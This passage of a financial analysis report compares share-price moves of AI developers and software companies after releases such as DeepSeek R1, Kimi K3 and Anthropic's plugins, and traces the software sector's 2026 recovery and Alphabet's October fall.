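The two Chinese releases that Taboga compared show more directly how the developers' shares moved, because he lists each company's return. His figures are price changes that are not adjusted for the market. The last column adds 3 February for comparison.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 | Plugins, 3 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
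| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% | −1.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% | −2.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% | −2.9% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% | −2.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

The four developers' shares did not move together in response to DeepSeek R1. Amazon and Meta rose while the market fell. According to Taboga, investors took R1's low reported costs as a sign that AI would need fewer advanced chips than they had assumed. That was bad for Nvidia, but companies that buy chips can gain from needing fewer. Meta's rise is consistent with this, and with the idea that investors worry about how much the developers spend.

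Kimi K3 offered no such prospect of savings because its prices were close to those of other leading models. It was mainly another strong competitor. All four developers' shares fell, though Microsoft's hardly moved. Shares in two Chinese AI laboratories fell much further, Zhipu's by 35.1% and MiniMax's by 17.1%. Contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and tied to the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%, respectively.

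Alphabet lost the most of the four after both Chinese releases and the least on 3 February. Microsoft lost the most on 3 February and the least after Kimi K3. One explanation is that Kimi K3 competed with Alphabet's and Meta's models, whereas Anthropic's tool competed with Microsoft's office software. These rankings are weak evidence, partly because the gaps between the developers on 3 February were small. Taboga also warns that both periods fell in results season, and that in July investors were also revaluing chipmakers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

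DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. So the gap of two trading days between the plugins' release and the falls of 3 February is no reason to dismiss the plugins as a cause.

Taboga's comparison includes no threatened firms, so it can't show whether they fell alongside the developers. On other days in February 2026, the developers did not reliably fall when AI news hurt a threatened industry. On 9 February, shares in the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson fell 12.1% on news of an insurance app inside ChatGPT, while Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet all rose. Three days later, freight brokers fell on fears of AI, and the developers fell too.

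### The software recovery

Software shares kept falling after the first week of February. The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its April low, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). That month, on 9 April, Amazon's shares rose more than 5%.

The sector hit a second low on 23 July, when it was down 22% for the year. According to 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, software and services shares then rose 24% within about a month, while the S&P 500 rose 3.3%. They were still down roughly 3% for the year.

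Company results helped. By late August, 13 software companies in the S&P 500 had reported, with profits 10% above forecasts on average, and only one had missed its revenue forecast. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities said there was no sign yet of slower growth or lower profit margins. An unconfirmed report that the investment firm Silver Lake was in talks to buy Workday also encouraged investors, since a buyer who expected AI to ruin the company would be unlikely to want it.

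Earlier in the year, many investors had bought chipmakers and shorted software companies, a trade that lost money during the recovery. From 23 July to late August, a broad index of software shares rose 19% while the main index of chip shares fell 4.9%. *Software Stocks Soar in Rotational Trade* (Bleeker, 2026) describes the same shift on a single day, 18 August, when investors sold AI hardware companies and bought software. HubSpot rose 6% that day and Intuit 5%.

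On 6 October the S&P software index reached its highest level since November 2025, after its best quarter since 2020. Recovering from a 26% loss requires a 35% gain. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reports that one software fund had risen 41% since April.

Analysts had raised their forecasts for the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that several analysts concluded fears of disruption had been largely overstated. In August, Henriques (2026) had already called the selling "a misguided panic" in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*.

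Most of the summer's gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) reports that the median share price of 49 software companies rose 45% between the end of June and early October. The median ratio of price to expected profit rose 32%, while profit per share rose only 8%.

The short formula for a share price gives an idea of how much investors' opinions had to change to produce that 32% rise. The threatened firm in the first example had a discount rate of 8% and, after investors lowered their forecast, expected growth of 3%, a difference of 5 percentage points. For the price to rise 32% with cash flow unchanged, that difference has to shrink to 3.8 points. Investors therefore only had to raise their growth forecast by a little over one percentage point, or accept a return lower by the same amount. The February fall had also come from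 small changes in opinion about the distant future.

### Which companies the recovery left out

The software index is an imperfect measure of the threatened firms because it includes security companies, which benefited from AI as customers sought protection from AI-assisted attacks. The share prices of CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had each at least doubled by early October. According to 中财网, the median security company gained 58% over the summer, compared with 40% for the median maker of business applications and 36% for the median maker of software for a single industry.

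The index also includes Microsoft, so a rise in the index is partly a rise in a listed AI developer. It leaves out RELX, Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer because they are not in the S&P 500. Salesforce's recovery would not imply theirs, because a strong quarter for business software is weak evidence of whether lawyers will keep paying for legal databases.

Some software companies may have missed much of the recovery as well. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), dated 22 November, reports that Salesforce's shares fell 16% that week and that ServiceNow's were down almost 43% for the year. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an index that had reached an 11-month high only weeks earlier, unless other companies supplied most of the gain.

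The threatened software firms' businesses did better than their shares. Before Salesforce reported on 2 December, analysts expected its quarterly revenue to be 11.7% higher than a year earlier, after growth of 10.8% in the previous quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026). Investors had expected Salesforce to lose customers to AI, but it was still growing ten months after Anthropic released the plugins. This doesn't prove those investors wrong, because in February they were worried about growth several years away.

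### Alphabet's fall in October

Alphabet's shares closed 12.64% lower on 29 October, the day after it published its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). None of the four developers' shares had fallen that far in a single day in January or February.

Google Cloud's revenue had grown 103% in a year, to $31 billion, so the cloud business was not the problem. Investors had welcomed growth of 48% in February. But Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in three months, more than half its total for 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet's operations must therefore have generated about $42.3 billion, and it had to cover the rest from savings or borrowing.

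Alphabet's total revenue also fell short of forecasts, which The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) attributes to weakness in search, the company's most important business. Search revenue grew 12%. Profit was $2.12 per share, about 30% less than the $3.01 analysts expected, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). The article points to the difficulty of making money from AI answers.

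If AI answers earn less than the ordinary search results they replace, Alphabet resembles a threatened firm. Its AI would be taking income from its own older product, just as Claude might take income from Microsoft Office. A shareholder could then sell Alphabet shares both because the technology is popular and because it is expensive.

Two estimates of the loss in Alphabet's market value, made during trading that day, were $480 billion and $511 billion. Both are more than nine times what Alphabet spent on equipment in the quarter, so shareholders must also have changed their expectations for later years, as they did with Amazon in February.

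Alphabet's shares had fallen only 0.6% in February, the day after it forecast about $60 billion more spending than analysts expected. So share prices can move very differently even when spending is high and cloud growth is fast. The main differences in October were that profit fell far short of forecasts and cash no longer covered the spending.

Microsoft's shares fell 10% after its January results, which showed Azure growing 39%. At the end of July it reported its fastest cloud growth in four years, and its shares made their largest one-day gain since October 2008, according to 财联社. Software shares were recovering at the same time, so the gain may reflect relief about both its cloud business and its office software. Meta's and Amazon's shares had moved in opposite directions after their results at the start of the year.

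### When worries about money reached software

Investors sold software companies again in October, for a reason almost opposite to February's. On 16 October, ServiceNow and Palantir fell about 5% during trading and Salesforce about 4%. In *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*, Moadel (2026) attributes the falls to doubts about who would pay for the data centres behind the companies' growth.

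Investors now seemed to regard software companies as businesses that needed AI to grow. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial told Sunil that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many of them. By investors' reasoning in February, a shortage of money for data centres should have been good news for ServiceNow, because it would slow down the agents that might replace its users.

In November the problems mainly affected AI companies. MarketWatch lists the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worries about financing, and the prospect of more political scrutiny after the midterm elections. Profits at the Magnificent 7 grew 27% in the third quarter, compared with 34.7% at the other companies in the S&P 500. If final results confirm those figures, it will be the first time since late 2022 that the seven's profits have grown more slowly than those of the rest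 of the index.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought even modestly good results from Salesforce and Adobe would remind investors that not all technology companies depended on enthusiasm for AI. His comment suggests that investors no longer saw the two groups as rising and falling together.

### What the separation implies for the proposed causes

If the developers' shares fell because of what the companies spent, their biggest falls should come after their own results, whatever is happening to legal software. Microsoft's fall on 29 January, Amazon's on 6 February and Alphabet's on 29 October all fit this pattern. The smaller falls of 3 February do not, because none of the four reported that day. Alphabet's case is also less clear, because the weakness in search could explain part of its fall.

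If the developers' shares fell because a rival succeeded, the damage should depend on what the rival sells. The ranking of the four developers after Kimi K3 and after the plugins weakly supports this explanation. Microsoft's jump in July is evidence against a lasting effect, because Anthropic had grown much stronger by then. However, Microsoft had been selling Claude inside Copilot since the spring, so Anthropic's progress no longer hurt it in the same way.

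Anthropic's shares were unlisted from February until 19 November. During that time, the shares of software firms and AI developers fell together, separated, and at times moved in opposite directions. Private ownership can explain why the indexes didn't include a gain for Anthropic, but it can't explain why the two groups fell in the same week, because it stayed the same even when they moved apart.

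Funds that are forced to sell usually finish within days or weeks. Software shares reached their low in April and came close to it again in July, far too late for sales forced by losses in early February to be the cause. Microsoft's partial rebound after 5 February is still the best evidence that forced selling played some part. Investors who later bet on chipmakers and against software had the opposite effect, because they pushed the prices of those two kinds of share apart.

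In the example with three futures, a lower chance of strong AI raises the threatened firm's shares and lowers the developer's. The August rise in software shares and fall in chip shares look like a change of that kind, although the software companies' better results are a simpler explanation for the rise in their shares. Alphabet in October looks more like the third future, in which AI works but does not pay, because its customers were buying twice as much computing power while its shareholders were receiving less cash.

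According to Sunil, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management said the real test for software companies' shares could come in the second half of 2027, when additional data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat. If so, the developers' spending, which reduced their own cash flow in 2026, would later put pressure on software companies too.
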